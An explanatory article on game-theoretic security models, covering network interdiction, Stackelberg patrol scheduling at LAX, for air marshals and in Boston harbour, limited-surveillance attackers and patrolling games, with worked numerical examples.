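# Security games beyond interdiction: anti-terrorism, delayed interdiction and advanced persistent threats as game-theoretic models

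## What security games are and what interdiction models assume

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards, patrols or sensors to protect everything, and an attacker, who plans around that shortage. These models draw on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, and on operations research, the study of how to use scarce resources well. Police at Los Angeles airport began using one in 2007 to randomise their road checkpoints, and the US air marshals and Coast Guard have adopted others, according to *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018).

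In network interdiction, an older branch of security games, an adversary has to cross a network of roads, rivers or rail lines, and the defender chooses where to block the way. Models of terrorist attacks, police pursuits and long computer intrusions use the mathematics of interdiction but have to drop some of its assumptions.

### Players, strategies and equilibria

In the basic security game, the defender has a set of targets and a smaller number of resources, such as guards or dog teams. A pure strategy is one complete plan. The defender's plan assigns every resource to a target, and the attacker's plan is a choice of target. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which a player draws one at random. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one of the players. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014)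 assumes that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether the defender covers it, so four numbers describe each target. It also assumes that cover always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards, each of whom can protect one target. The last column shows the defender's best mixed strategy.

| Target | Defender's payoff, covered | Defender's payoff, uncovered | Attacker's payoff, covered | Attacker's payoff, uncovered | Chance of a guard |
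|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | −2 | −10 | −5 | 10 | 2/3 |

An attacker who knows these chances can work out what each target is worth. Target 4 is worth 2/3 × (−5) + 1/3 × 10 = 0, and the other three are also worth zero, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one target over another. If the defender moved cover from one target to another, the attacker would gain by hitting the target that lost cover. The defender, however, loses 0.5 on average from an attack on target 1 and about 4.7 from an attack on target 4. The usual solution assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender would like best, here target 1. The defender can bring this about by taking a tiny amount of cover away from target 1, which makes it slightly more attractive than the others.

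A best response is the plan that does best against a given strategy of the other player. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds after learning it. The attacker learns the probabilities, for example by watching for weeks, but not the plan drawn for a particular night. If neither side can watch the other, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

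These two ideas can give different answers. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with a game where one player picks *a* or *b* and the other picks *c* or *d*. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are (1, 1) for *a* and *c*, (3, 0) for *a* and *d*, (0, 0) for *b* and *c*, and (2, 1) for *b* and *d*. When both move at once, *a* always earns the first player one more than *b*, so the first player plays *a*, the second plays *c*, and each gets 1. If the first player instead commits publicly to playing *a* and *b* with equal probability, which would be a mistake in simultaneous play, the second player expects 0.5 from either reply. If the reply is *d*, the first player gets 2.5 on average, more than double the payoff from simultaneous play.

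In a finite two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, the Nash and Stackelberg solutions give the defender the same result, so it makes no difference to the defender whether the attacker has observed the defender's strategy. Most of the interdiction literature takes advantage of this by assuming a zero-sum game, which is an idealisation. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the games behind the deployed systems are not zero-sum, since a terrorist group may care about the cost of an attack or its propaganda value in ways that do not mirror the defender's losses.

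### Network interdiction, from railways to drug routes

In this literature, a network is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called arcs. Wollmer (1963), in *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, asked which single rail link an attacker should destroy to hurt an enemy's supply traffic. If the enemy has unlimited trains, the attacker should cut the link whose loss most reduces the number of trains the system can carry. If trains are scarce, the attacker should cut the link whose loss forces them onto the longest routes.

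A year later, Wollmer (1964) considered removing several arcs at once in *Removing Arcs from a Network*. The motive was the sensitivity of a road system to repairs and traffic accidents, with no enemy involved. The method uses the theorem that the largest flow a network can carry equals the smallest total capacity of any cut, where a cut is a set of arcs that every route from source to destination must use at least once. If one can draw the network on paper without crossing lines (with an extra line running off the page from both the source and the destination), each cut corresponds to a route through a second network, the dual, whose arc lengths are the capacities of the first. To find the *n* arcs whose removal reduces the maximum flow most, one finds the shortest route through the dual when *n* of its arcs can be given length zero. The problem is much harder on networks that can't be drawn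 this way. R. Kevin Wood proved it strongly NP-complete, and no known method for such problems stays fast on large cases.

Wollmer's interdictor makes one fixed choice, and traffic then flows around the gap. In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, Washburn and Wood (1995) let both sides randomise. An evader picks a path between two nodes while an interdictor sets up an inspection point on one arc. Each arc has a known probability that the inspector detects an evader who crosses it. The evader tries to minimise the probability of detection and the interdictor tries to maximise it, so the game is zero-sum. The model simplifies US and allied efforts against drug shipments through Latin America and the Caribbean. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (2018) interprets this kind of mixed strategy as a randomised dispatch of inspectors.

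*On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) shows how much randomising helps an interdictor who removes a set number of arcs, Γ, to reduce a flow of goods. An interdictor who randomises and keeps the draw hidden does exactly as well as one who sees the planned flow before choosing which arcs to remove. A fixed and visible choice can let through up to Γ + 1 times as much, and some networks reach this limit.

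### One guard and two routes

The smallest case of the Washburn and Wood game has two routes and one guard. If the guard and the evader choose the same route, the guard detects the evader with probability 0.9 on the first route and 0.6 on the second. The table gives the chance of catching the evader for each pair of choices.

| | Evader takes route 1 | Evader takes route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on route 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
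| Guard on route 2 | 0 | 0.6 |

Suppose the guard stands on route 1 with probability *p*. An evader then runs a risk of 0.9*p* on route 1 and 0.6(1 − *p*) on route 2. If the two risks differ, the evader takes the safer route, so the guard does best by making them equal. Setting 0.9*p* = 0.6 − 0.6*p* gives *p* = 0.4 and a risk of 0.36 on either route.

The same holds for the evader. An evader who takes route 1 with probability 0.4 faces a risk of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if the guard is on route 1 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the guard is on route 2. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is zero-sum, the guard could announce its probabilities without losing anything.

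If the guard is posted permanently on route 1, where detection works best, an evader who knows this takes route 2 and gets through every time. A permanent guard on route 2 fails in the same way. Choosing the guard's route with a fair coin also does worse than the equilibrium, because it leaves detection risks of 0.45 on route 1 and 0.30 on route 2, and the evader takes route 2. A fixed guard does well against an evader who knows nothing about the posting: if the evader flips a coin, a guard on route 1 catches 45 per cent. But that result lasts only until somebody notices where the guard stands, whereas the equilibrium detection probability of 0.36 holds against any evader.

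The guard spends more time on the route where guarding is less effective. For two routes with detection chances *d*₁ and *d*₂, the probability of catching the evader is 1/(1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂). If *d*₁ is 0.9 and *d*₂ is 0.6, better equipment that raises *d*₁ to 1.0 increases this probability only to 0.375, while equipment that raises *d*₂ to 0.7 increases it to about 0.394.

The formula extends to whole networks, again using Wollmer's cuts. Any mixed strategy of the evader amounts to one unit of flow spread over the arcs, where the flow on an arc is the chance that the evader uses it. To keep the risk of capture at or below *v* wherever the guard stands, the evader must keep the flow on each arc at or below *v* divided by that arc's detection chance. If each arc has a capacity of one over its detection chance, the probability of capture is one divided by the maximum flow. The guard should divide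 time among the arcs of the minimum cut in proportion to their capacities. Washburn and Wood could therefore solve the game quickly, even though the number of paths grows very rapidly with the size of the network.

Now suppose both routes end at the same bridge, where a guard detects the evader half the time. The bridge has capacity 2, less than the two routes' combined 2.78, so it is the minimum cut. The guard should stand there every night and will catch the evader with probability 0.5. A fixed post is right here because the evader cannot go around it. If the probability of detection at the bridge were only 0.3, the guard should go back to the 0.4 and 0.6 split between the routes.

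### What the classic model leaves out

In this example, the guard appears on whichever route is drawn, without having to travel there. Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Layered Graph Security Games*, object that most interdiction models let the defender "teleport" in this way, and that most security games let the attacker do the same by appearing at a chosen target. This assumption matters little for a checkpoint that officers set up once a day. It matters much more for a foot patrol, because a patrol at the north gate cannot reach the south gate within a minute, and an attacker who times the patrol can exploit the gap. The paper proposes a layered graph, which contains one copy of the network for each time step, so that a path through it specifies both a route and its timing.

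The classic game also assumes that interception happens before any harm. Its payoff is only the chance of detection, so stopping an evader on the last arc counts the same as stopping it on the first. This suits a drug shipment, which does its damage after delivery, but it fits a bomber poorly and fails for a thief who copies files at every step.

The Washburn and Wood game also doesn't model time. A smuggler who arrives a month late does as well as one who arrives on time, and neither side loses anything by waiting.

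Two weaknesses with similar names are easy to confuse when discussing imperfect information. Partial observation means that a player does not know the full state of the game, for example where the attacker is. Partial interception means that the defender may meet the attacker and still fail to stop the attack. The two-route game has both. With the same equipment, a guard who could see which route the evader had taken would catch the evader with probability 0.6, because the evader would choose route 2. A guard with perfect detection on both routes who could not see the evader's choice would catch the evader with probability 0.5. With both weaknesses, the probability is 0.36. In this game, being unable to see the evader's choice lowers the probability of capture more than imperfect detection does, though other detection probabilities can reverse that.

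Some papers model partial interception. *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) studies a defender who places detectors on a pipeline network against an attacker who can strike several components at once. Infrared cameras work poorly on buried pipes, and sun, rain and wind interfere with inspection drones, so the probability that a detector catches an attack within its range depends on its location. The ranges overlap, and the payoff is the expected number of undetected attacks. If two detectors each detect half of the attacks on a pipe and fail independently, a quarter of the attacks go undetected.

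Partial observation is the harder of the two to model, particularly when neither side can see everything. Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) model a cyber attack as a plan, a sequence of steps such as scanning a machine and exploiting a flaw, and the defender as an interdictor who blocks steps by patching. The attacker may not know which machines are vulnerable, and the defender may not know what access the attacker already has. The attacker can draw inferences from each patch, so the defender can patch to mislead. They describe this version, in which the attacker is unsure of the system's true state, as an open computational problem.

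### Delayed interdiction and persistent threats

"Delayed interdiction" has two senses, and authors do not always say which they mean. In one, the defender acts after the attack, when the police try to catch the attacker. *Optimal Escape Interdiction on Transportation Networks* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2017) models officers who respond to a crime while the attacker chooses an escape path and a driving speed through traffic that changes with time.

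In the other sense of delayed interdiction, the attacker is delayed. The defender may never catch anybody but gains by making a journey take longer. If a supply truck can choose between a three-hour road and a five-hour road, blocking the shorter one makes the cargo arrive two hours late. Wollmer's advice about an enemy with few trains was already of this kind. The modern form is shortest-path interdiction, in which the defender removes arcs to make the adversary's best remaining route as long or costly as possible. Ketkov and Prokopyev (2018), in *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*, study repeated interdiction by a defender who begins with incomplete knowledge of a network that the evader knows fully. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (2026) addresses several pairs of start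 and end points at once. Zheng and Albert (2019) apply the idea to computer security in *Interdiction models for delaying adversarial attacks against critical information technology infrastructure*, choosing cost-effective security measures to delay several adversaries for as long as possible. Černý and colleagues list delayed interdiction among their applications, and they mean it in this sense, since the game they go on to build is about supply lines in war.

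The last kind of adversary may welcome delay. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled and well-resourced intruder who enters a chosen organisation's computer network by stealth and stays for a long time, to steal information, disrupt the organisation's work or prepare to do so later. NIST, the US standards agency, also defines an APT as pursuing its aims repeatedly and adapting to the defender's efforts to resist. The interdictor's question of where to block the way still applies while an APT is trying to get in. Once the intruder is inside, harm builds up with every day of access, so a defender who interdicts the intrusion on day 200 has still lost 199 days of files.

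## Patrol schedules used at Los Angeles airport, on US flights and in Boston harbour

Between 2007 and 2011, three US security forces began to plan patrols with software that solves a security game. Police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) used ARMOR for road checkpoints and dog teams, the Federal Air Marshal Service used IRIS for marshals on international flights, and the Coast Guard used PROTECT for boat patrols in Boston. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built all three with the agencies' help. The group also wrote the main published evaluations, sometimes with agency staff as co-authors.

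### Patrols that an attacker can watch

The agencies don't publish their patrol probabilities, but all three systems use Stackelberg games and so assume that an attacker has learnt these probabilities by watching. In these games, the defender is the leader and the attacker is the follower.

One patrol can cover either of two targets, worth 4 and 2 to the attacker, who gains nothing by attacking a covered target. If the patrol covers the first target with probability *c*, the attacker expects 4(1 − *c*) from attacking it and 2*c* from attacking the second. At *c* = 2/3, both equal 4/3. Any other value of *c* raises one of these payoffs, so 4/3 is the least the defender can hold the attacker to. Covering each target half the time would let the attacker expect 2 from attacking the first.

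With two targets, the best cover happens to be in proportion to their values, but this no longer holds when a third target worth 1 is added. Proportional cover would then be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the attacker could expect about 1.71 by attacking the first target. The defender does better to keep the two-target split and leave the third target unguarded, because an attacker who can expect 4/3 at either of the other targets will not choose one worth 1.

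In this example the attacker is indifferent between the two main targets, but the defender may prefer an attack on one of them. Suppose a successful attack costs the defender 4 at the first target and 10 at the second. With *c* = 2/3, the defender's average loss is 4/3 if the first target is attacked and 20/3 if the second is. ARMOR and IRIS settle such ties in the defender's favour, as in the earlier example with four targets. This solution is called the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The weak version assumes that a tied attacker picks the target that hurts the defender most, and it may have no solution. Here the defender could get as close as it liked to a loss of 4/3 by covering the first target slightly less than two-thirds of the time, but at exactly two-thirds the loss would jump to 20/3.

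Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, tested whether the way attackers break ties affects the defender's payoff at LAX. They solved the dog-patrol game 161 times for each number of dog teams, with attackers who broke ties in the defender's favour, at random, or against the defender. The payoff hardly changed.

### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

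In August 2007 the airport police began using ARMOR to schedule checkpoints on the roads into the airport and patrols by bomb-sniffing dogs in the eight terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, first described the system. The police enter the number of checkpoints or dog teams, the days and the time slots, and ARMOR builds a separate game for each slot. The payoffs come from formulas that security experts supplied, based on factors such as passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attack would bring. Each game is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, with several types of attacker, from well-funded terrorist groups to amateurs, each with its own payoffs and probability of being the one the police face.

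Listing every possible assignment of patrols would be wasteful. Three dog teams can cover eight terminals in 56 ways, and with thousands of flights the list would be far too long to write down. Since the payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target has cover, the solver can work with one coverage probability per target. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. For each type of attacker, it guesses one target that this type will attack.
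2. It looks for coverage probabilities, within the number of patrols available, that make each guess a best response for that type.
3. It computes the defender's payoff, averaged over the types, and keeps the combination with the highest average.

In the two-target example, this means solving the problem once assuming the attacker hits the first target, once assuming the second, and keeping the better answer. The real solver handles all the guesses together, as yes-or-no variables in a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which fast general software exists. ARMOR's first solver was DOBSS. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes a faster one, ERASER-C, for both ARMOR and IRIS.

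The program then draws a schedule from the probabilities and displays it as a spreadsheet. Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint at a particular hour, but Taylor and colleagues report that the officers did not change the schedules.

The old checkpoint schedules were predictable. The police staffed one checkpoint for a whole day and moved it in a fixed sequence that eventually repeated, with some random changes. Jain and colleagues found that no checkpoint ever appeared on two consecutive days, a pattern people typically produce when they try to be random. They simulated an attacker who watched for up to 100 days and used simple pattern recognition. Averaged over 100 trials, the game-theoretic schedule gave the defender a higher reward than either a cyclic schedule or a random schedule that never used the same checkpoint two days running.

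In four games built from LAX data, six dog teams sent to terminals uniformly at random earned the defender −1.47 on average, while three teams scheduled by the solver earned 1.11 and six earned 4.41. The attacker in these games behaves exactly as the solver assumes and has exactly the payoffs the solver uses, so the comparison shows how much the defender can gain from solving the game when its model of the attacker is accurate.

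Taylor and colleagues tested part of that proviso on people. Volunteers played a game about pirates guarding treasure, structured like an attack on a terminal, and earned money according to how well they did. Different volunteers saw none, some or all of the pirates' strategy. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random ones in every condition, often by a lot. Some newer strategies, designed to exploit the mistakes people make, did better than ARMOR's. Terrorists may behave differently from laboratory volunteers, however.

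Police checkpoints turned up 4 drug offences between April 2006 and July 2007, before ARMOR, and 30 in 2008. Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into this increase because the number of checkpoints varied. According to Taylor and colleagues, the police ran one checkpoint a day before ARMOR and several afterwards, because the security budget had grown. More checkpoints find more drugs however the roads are chosen, and drug seizures are weak evidence of how well checkpoints stop bombs.

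### IRIS and the air marshals

In October 2009, the Federal Air Marshal Service began pilot use of IRIS, which Tsai, Rathi and colleagues (2009) introduced. IRIS uses the same kind of game with flights as targets, but at a different scale and with different constraints. A marshal based in New York can't board a flight leaving Los Angeles, and a marshal who flies out has to fly back. The unit of planning is therefore a tour of flights that one person can take.

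Tours restrict the possible probabilities of covering each flight. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with one marshal and three flights, where the only legal tours cover flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. Every tour includes flight 2, so the marshal can't spend half the time on flight 1 and half on flight 3 while leaving flight 2 uncovered. The solver assigns probabilities to tours, limited by the number of marshals at each office, and calculates each flight's coverage by adding the probabilities of the tours that contain it.

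The model also requires four payoffs for each flight. Entering them individually would have meant supplying 10,284 numbers for the 2,571 flights in a test on one week of real data. The developers instead asked the air marshals to score attributes of flights, and software combined the scores into a value for each flight. This took 114 entries, regardless of the number of flights. The formula is secret, but factors such as the number of passengers and the countries involved plausibly matter.

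Jain and colleagues compared IRIS's strategy with a uniform random one on the same week of flights. In the largest region, the uniform schedule achieved 81 per cent of the solver's payoff. The flights in this test were real, but the payoffs and the marshals' home cities were made up. The Air Marshal Service did its own evaluation and told the developers that the system met its requirements, without giving details. So the public evidence for IRIS is this simulation and the service's decision to go ahead.

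### PROTECT and attackers who make mistakes

The Coast Guard began using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011. Defense Media Network reports that planners considered every US port as a test site and chose Boston for its fairly simple geography and mix of infrastructure. New York followed in early 2012, and the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach after that, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

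A boat patrol is a loop that starts and ends at the base, within a time limit. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, first tried to let a boat go from any target to almost any other. That required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and seemed to micromanage the crews, so they grouped the targets into nine patrol areas. A crew can make a short or a long visit to each area, and a longer visit has a higher chance of stopping an attack. If a visit stops half of attacks on a target, and the defender's payoff there is 150 for a foiled attack and −50 for a successful one, then the defender's expected payoff from the visit is 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (−50) = 50.

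This is a model of partial interception, since a boat can be in the right area and still fail to stop an attack, but it does not include timing. PROTECT merges all patrols that make the same visits in a different order, and it drops any patrol that another one beats everywhere. With a limit of 90 minutes per patrol, this cut the memory needed from 540 megabytes to 20 and the running time from 30 seconds to 11. Merging is harmless if the attacker just picks a target and the attack is instantaneous, but not if the attack takes time or the attacker has to travel to the target.

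What was new in PROTECT was the attacker. ARMOR and IRIS assume an attacker who always picks the best target, however small the difference. PROTECT uses quantal response, a model from behavioural economics in which people usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. If *U*ᵢ is what the attacker expects from target *i*, the probability of an attack there is

*q*ᵢ = exp(λ*U*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ*U*ⱼ),

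where the sum runs over all targets and λ measures how precise the attacker is. At λ = 0 every target is equally likely, and as λ grows the attacker approaches perfect rationality.

In the two-target example, the old cover of 2/3 on the first target makes both targets worth 4/3 to the attacker, so a quantal attacker picks each half the time, whatever λ is. Raising that cover to 0.7 makes the first target worth 1.2 and the second 1.4. A perfect attacker would then choose the second, but a quantal attacker with λ = 1.5 still chooses the first 43 per cent of the time. If the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, the average loss falls from 1.33 to 1.31. The extra cover on the more valuable target helps the defender because some attackers still go there by mistake.

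The gain here is about 0.02, and the loss against a perfect attacker is about 0.07. Whether the gain justifies the risk depends on λ, which nobody can measure for terrorists. After discussions with Coast Guard experts, Shieh and colleagues ruled out both extremes, settled on a range from 0.5 to 4, and chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range. They call the choice of λ a complex issue and leave it for future work. The value of λ also depends on the units of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so 1.5 can't simply be reused at a port that scores payoffs differently.

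In simulations with the Boston payoffs, the quantal plan, computed for λ = 1.5, did better than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker throughout the range of interest. Shieh and colleagues then added errors, with 200 random samples for each setting. When crews failed to deliver the planned cover, with the probability at each target off by as much as 0.1 or 0.2, the quantal plan did better at every value of λ they tried. This is because a plan against a perfectly rational attacker makes several targets equally bad for the defender, and an error is likely to leave one of them worse than the rest. The quantal plan usually has only one worst target, so random errors are less likely to hit it.

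Quantal response is awkward to extend from targets to routes. A network can have an enormous number of routes, and the formula treats each one as a separate option even when two are almost the same. Suppose an attacker can enter by a north gate or a south gate, and all routes are equally attractive. With one route to each gate, the formula predicts that half of attackers go north. If the northern route splits in two for its last hundred metres, the prediction rises to two-thirds, although nothing important has changed. Transport planners met this problem when they modelled commuters, and they use nested versions of the formula, in which people choose a group of similar options and then an option within it. Some later security games use nested choice too.

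### Evidence when attacks are rare

The Boston system, unlike the airport ones, came with a record of actual patrols from before and after its introduction. Before PROTECT, the Coast Guard's patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another, and on some days crews visited a valuable area less often than a less valuable one. Afterwards the weekly dip disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits all week. This is good evidence that the software changed the schedule as its designers intended.

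The evidence about attackers is thinner. A Coast Guard team of mock attackers, judging the port from the point of view of a group linked to al-Qaeda, rated deterrence higher after PROTECT than before, but Shieh and colleagues give no figures. The same team also gave boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the improvement can't be credited to PROTECT alone. Crews reported illicit activity in the port after the change, having documented none before, with no increase in the number of boats. A change in how crews patrol or report could also produce that result.

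Coast Guard staff had some doubts about the schedules. One user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test, and asked whether the program was broken. It wasn't, because if each of 60 patrols starts at a random hour, any particular hour has about an 8 per cent chance of never coming up, so on average about two of the 24 will be missing.

Jain and colleagues did not evaluate a system by switching it on and off and comparing the results. They explain that this would take months, during which the number of travellers, the political situation and attackers' behaviour would all have to stay the same. Attackers who noticed the switching would also respond to it rather than to either schedule. Taylor and colleagues add that switching off protection to see what happens may be unethical.

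Even a long, honest experiment would provide little evidence of whether a patrol schedule works, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a port faces an average of one attack every ten years, and a new schedule halves that rate. The chance of five years without an attack is 78 per cent with the new schedule and 61 per cent with the old one, so such a period would do little to distinguish them. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because it consists of attacks that somebody decided not to make. The police also do not know how many weapons got past the checkpoints.

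The rarity of attacks also limits the data available for the models' inputs. In Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016), Tambe said there is plenty of data on past poaching for learning about poachers, whereas his team found relevant historical data sorely lacking for the airport and port projects. The payoffs at LAX and in Boston are therefore expert judgements. To check how much these judgements matter, Taylor and colleagues multiplied the defender's losses from successful attacks by four. The best strategy changed slightly with two checkpoints and not at all with one or three. This result is reassuring about one kind of error, but they warn that arbitrary changes in payoffs can produce arbitrary changes in the schedule.

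### Attackers who watch badly, or not at all

The analysis so far has assumed that the attacker knows the probabilities exactly. If the attacker isn't watching at all, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues, whose comparison of the two solutions appeared in the previous section, found a condition under which the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. If, for every set of targets a patrol can cover, it can also cover any subset and leave out the rest, then any strategy that is best to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

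Dog teams that cover one terminal at a time meet the condition, as does the patrol with two targets worth 4 and 2. In the two-target example, an attacker who can't see the patrol should hit the first target with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The patrol then prevents an average loss of 4/3 at either target, so it has no reason to change its schedule of covering the first target two-thirds of the time.

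Air marshals may not meet it. Imagine one marshal who can either fly a round trip or stay at home, with these payoffs:

| | Attacker, marshal aboard | Attacker, no marshal | Defender, marshal aboard | Defender, no marshal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound flight | 0 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Return flight | 1 | 2 | −6 | −9 |

If the attacker cannot observe the schedule, the marshal should always fly, since a marshal helps on either flight. But an attacker who knows the marshal always flies will choose the return flight, and the defender loses 6. If the marshal flies only two-thirds of the time, the attacker expects 4/3 from either flight. With the usual tie-break, the attacker then chooses the outbound flight, and the defender loses 1 on average. Staying at home some of the time draws the attack to the outbound flight, but only if the attacker can observe it. A marshal who could protect just the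 return flight could do this without staying at home.

Korzhyk and colleagues also tested games that broke the condition, and in most of them the committed strategy was still a Nash strategy. This no longer held when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

Real attackers are probably somewhere between the two extremes. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, by An, Kempe and colleagues, models an attacker who watches a fixed number of times and then strikes. The attacker starts with a belief about the defender's strategy and updates it from these observations using Bayes' rule. With two possible patrols and no initial leaning, the attacker's estimate of how often a patrol occurs is (times seen + 1) / (observations + 2). After one observation, the estimate is 2/3 for the patrol seen and 1/3 for the other.

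Surprisingly, the defender can do better when the attacker watches for longer. Suppose two targets are worth 1 and 0.99. An attacker who looks once always attacks the target that was unguarded at the time, so the defender has to split its cover almost evenly and loses about 0.497 on average. An attacker who looks twice may see each target guarded once, conclude that they are equally protected, and attack the one worth 1. The defender can prepare for this by guarding that target about 61 per cent of the time, which reduces its average loss to 0.469.

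To exploit this, the defender has to know how many times the attacker has observed the patrols. An and colleagues measured how much the defender loses by misjudging that number, using random games with five targets, one patrol and payoffs between −100 and 100. If the attacker looks five times and the defender plans for ten, the defender loses 8.2 compared with the right plan. If the defender plans for perfect surveillance, the loss is 35.9. On these figures, the deployed systems lose a lot by assuming perfect surveillance. A test with one dog team and the real payoffs from LAX also favoured the limited-surveillance plan.

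However, against an attacker who looks ten times, a defender who planned for one look gives up 41.0, while a defender who kept the old assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge gives up only 26.2. Planning for two or three looks is also worse than assuming perfect knowledge. An agency that has no idea how long attackers watch therefore has a decent case for keeping the pessimistic assumption.

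In *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, An, Brown and colleagues no longer fix the number of times the attacker observes the patrols. Each look has a cost, such as the risk of arrest, and after each one the attacker decides whether to strike or look again. Every new observation shifts the attacker's belief less than the one before, while the cost stays the same, so after some number of looks the attacker always strikes. With targets worth 4 and 2, a cost of 0.1 per look and no initial leaning in the attacker's belief, their upper bound on that number is 38. The defender no longer has to guess the number of looks, but still has to know the cost of a look and the attacker's initial belief.

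## Patrols against an attack that takes time

PROTECT does not account for the order of a boat's visits, which becomes a problem when attacks take time. A thief has to cut a painting out of its frame and a bomber has to set up a device, and a patroller who arrives before they finish can still stop them. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2011) built a model around this delay in *Patrolling games*.

### The patrolling game and its value

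The network has *n* nodes, such as the rooms of a museum, and an edge joins two nodes if the patroller can walk from one to the other in one period. A shift lasts *T* periods. The attacker picks a node and a block of *m* consecutive periods within the shift, where *m* is the attack duration (called the set-up time in the bomb-planting game). The patroller picks a walk, which in each period either stays at the same node or moves to an adjacent one. If the patroller is at the attacked node during any of the *m* periods, the patroller intercepts the attack and wins. Otherwise the attacker wins.

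Neither player sees the other's choice, and both can randomise. The patroller's payoff is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the average payoff is the probability of interception. The game is zero-sum and has a value *V*. This means the patroller has a mixed strategy that intercepts every possible attack with probability at least *V*, and the attacker has a mixed strategy that no walk intercepts with probability above *V*.

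The game can be one-off, in which case the shift happens once and the walk can end anywhere, or periodic, in which case the same shift repeats forever. In the periodic game, the walk must therefore end at or next to its starting point, and an attack can continue into the next shift. The results below are for the one-off game unless otherwise stated.

Two strategies give bounds on *V* for any network. A patroller who picks a node at random and stands there all shift intercepts any attack with probability 1/*n*. If the attacker fixes a block of *m* periods and picks a node at random, the patroller can visit at most *m* nodes in that time, so the probability of interception is at most *m*/*n*. The value therefore lies between 1/*n* and *m*/*n*. If the attack takes a single period, the two bounds are equal, and the patroller gains nothing by moving between nodes.

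### A closed tour of all the nodes

The patroller can reach the upper bound on any network with a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. The proof assumes that *m* is less than *n*, because otherwise a patroller who keeps following the cycle catches every attack.

1. The patroller picks a starting node at random, each with probability 1/*n*, and follows the tour in a fixed direction.
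2. During any block of *m* periods, the patroller visits *m* different nodes, which lie next to each other on the tour.
3. Because the start was random, that stretch of *m* nodes is equally likely to begin anywhere on the tour, so it contains the attacked node with probability *m*/*n*.
4. The attacker can hold the patroller to *m*/*n* by choosing a node at random, as above. The value is therefore exactly *m*/*n*.

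If five rooms form a ring and an attack lasts two periods, a patroller who starts in a random room and moves one room clockwise each period intercepts the attack with probability *V* = 2/5. For example, the patroller intercepts an attack on room 3 in periods 7 and 8 by being there in either period. Each case corresponds to a different starting room, so two of the five starts succeed. The same count holds for every other room and pair of consecutive periods. A second patroller walking the same tour two rooms behind would raise the probability to 4/5.

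In the periodic game the tour still achieves *m*/*n* if the length of the shift is a multiple of *n*. With other shift lengths the patroller has to waste some time getting back to the start. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki conclude from this that architects should include a circuit through all the rooms of a building that guards will have to patrol. Adding more corridors to a building that already has such a circuit doesn't raise the value.

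### Stars and lines

Now suppose the five rooms are a lobby and four wings that open only onto it, making the network a star. In two periods the patroller can check only one wing, because reaching another means going back through the lobby. An attacker who picks a wing at random is therefore caught with probability at most 1/4. The patroller can guarantee 1/4 by picking a wing at random and going back and forth between it and the lobby. For a star with *n* nodes, the value is *m*/(2(*n* − 1)) when *m* is at most 2(*n* − 1), which is about half the value for a ring of the same size.

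If the five rooms are in a row, the value is 1/3. The attacker picks room 1, 3 or 5 at random, and the patroller can visit at most one of these in two periods. The patroller picks one of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 4–5 at random and moves back and forth within it. Every room belongs to at least one pair, so the patroller catches any attack with probability at least 1/3.

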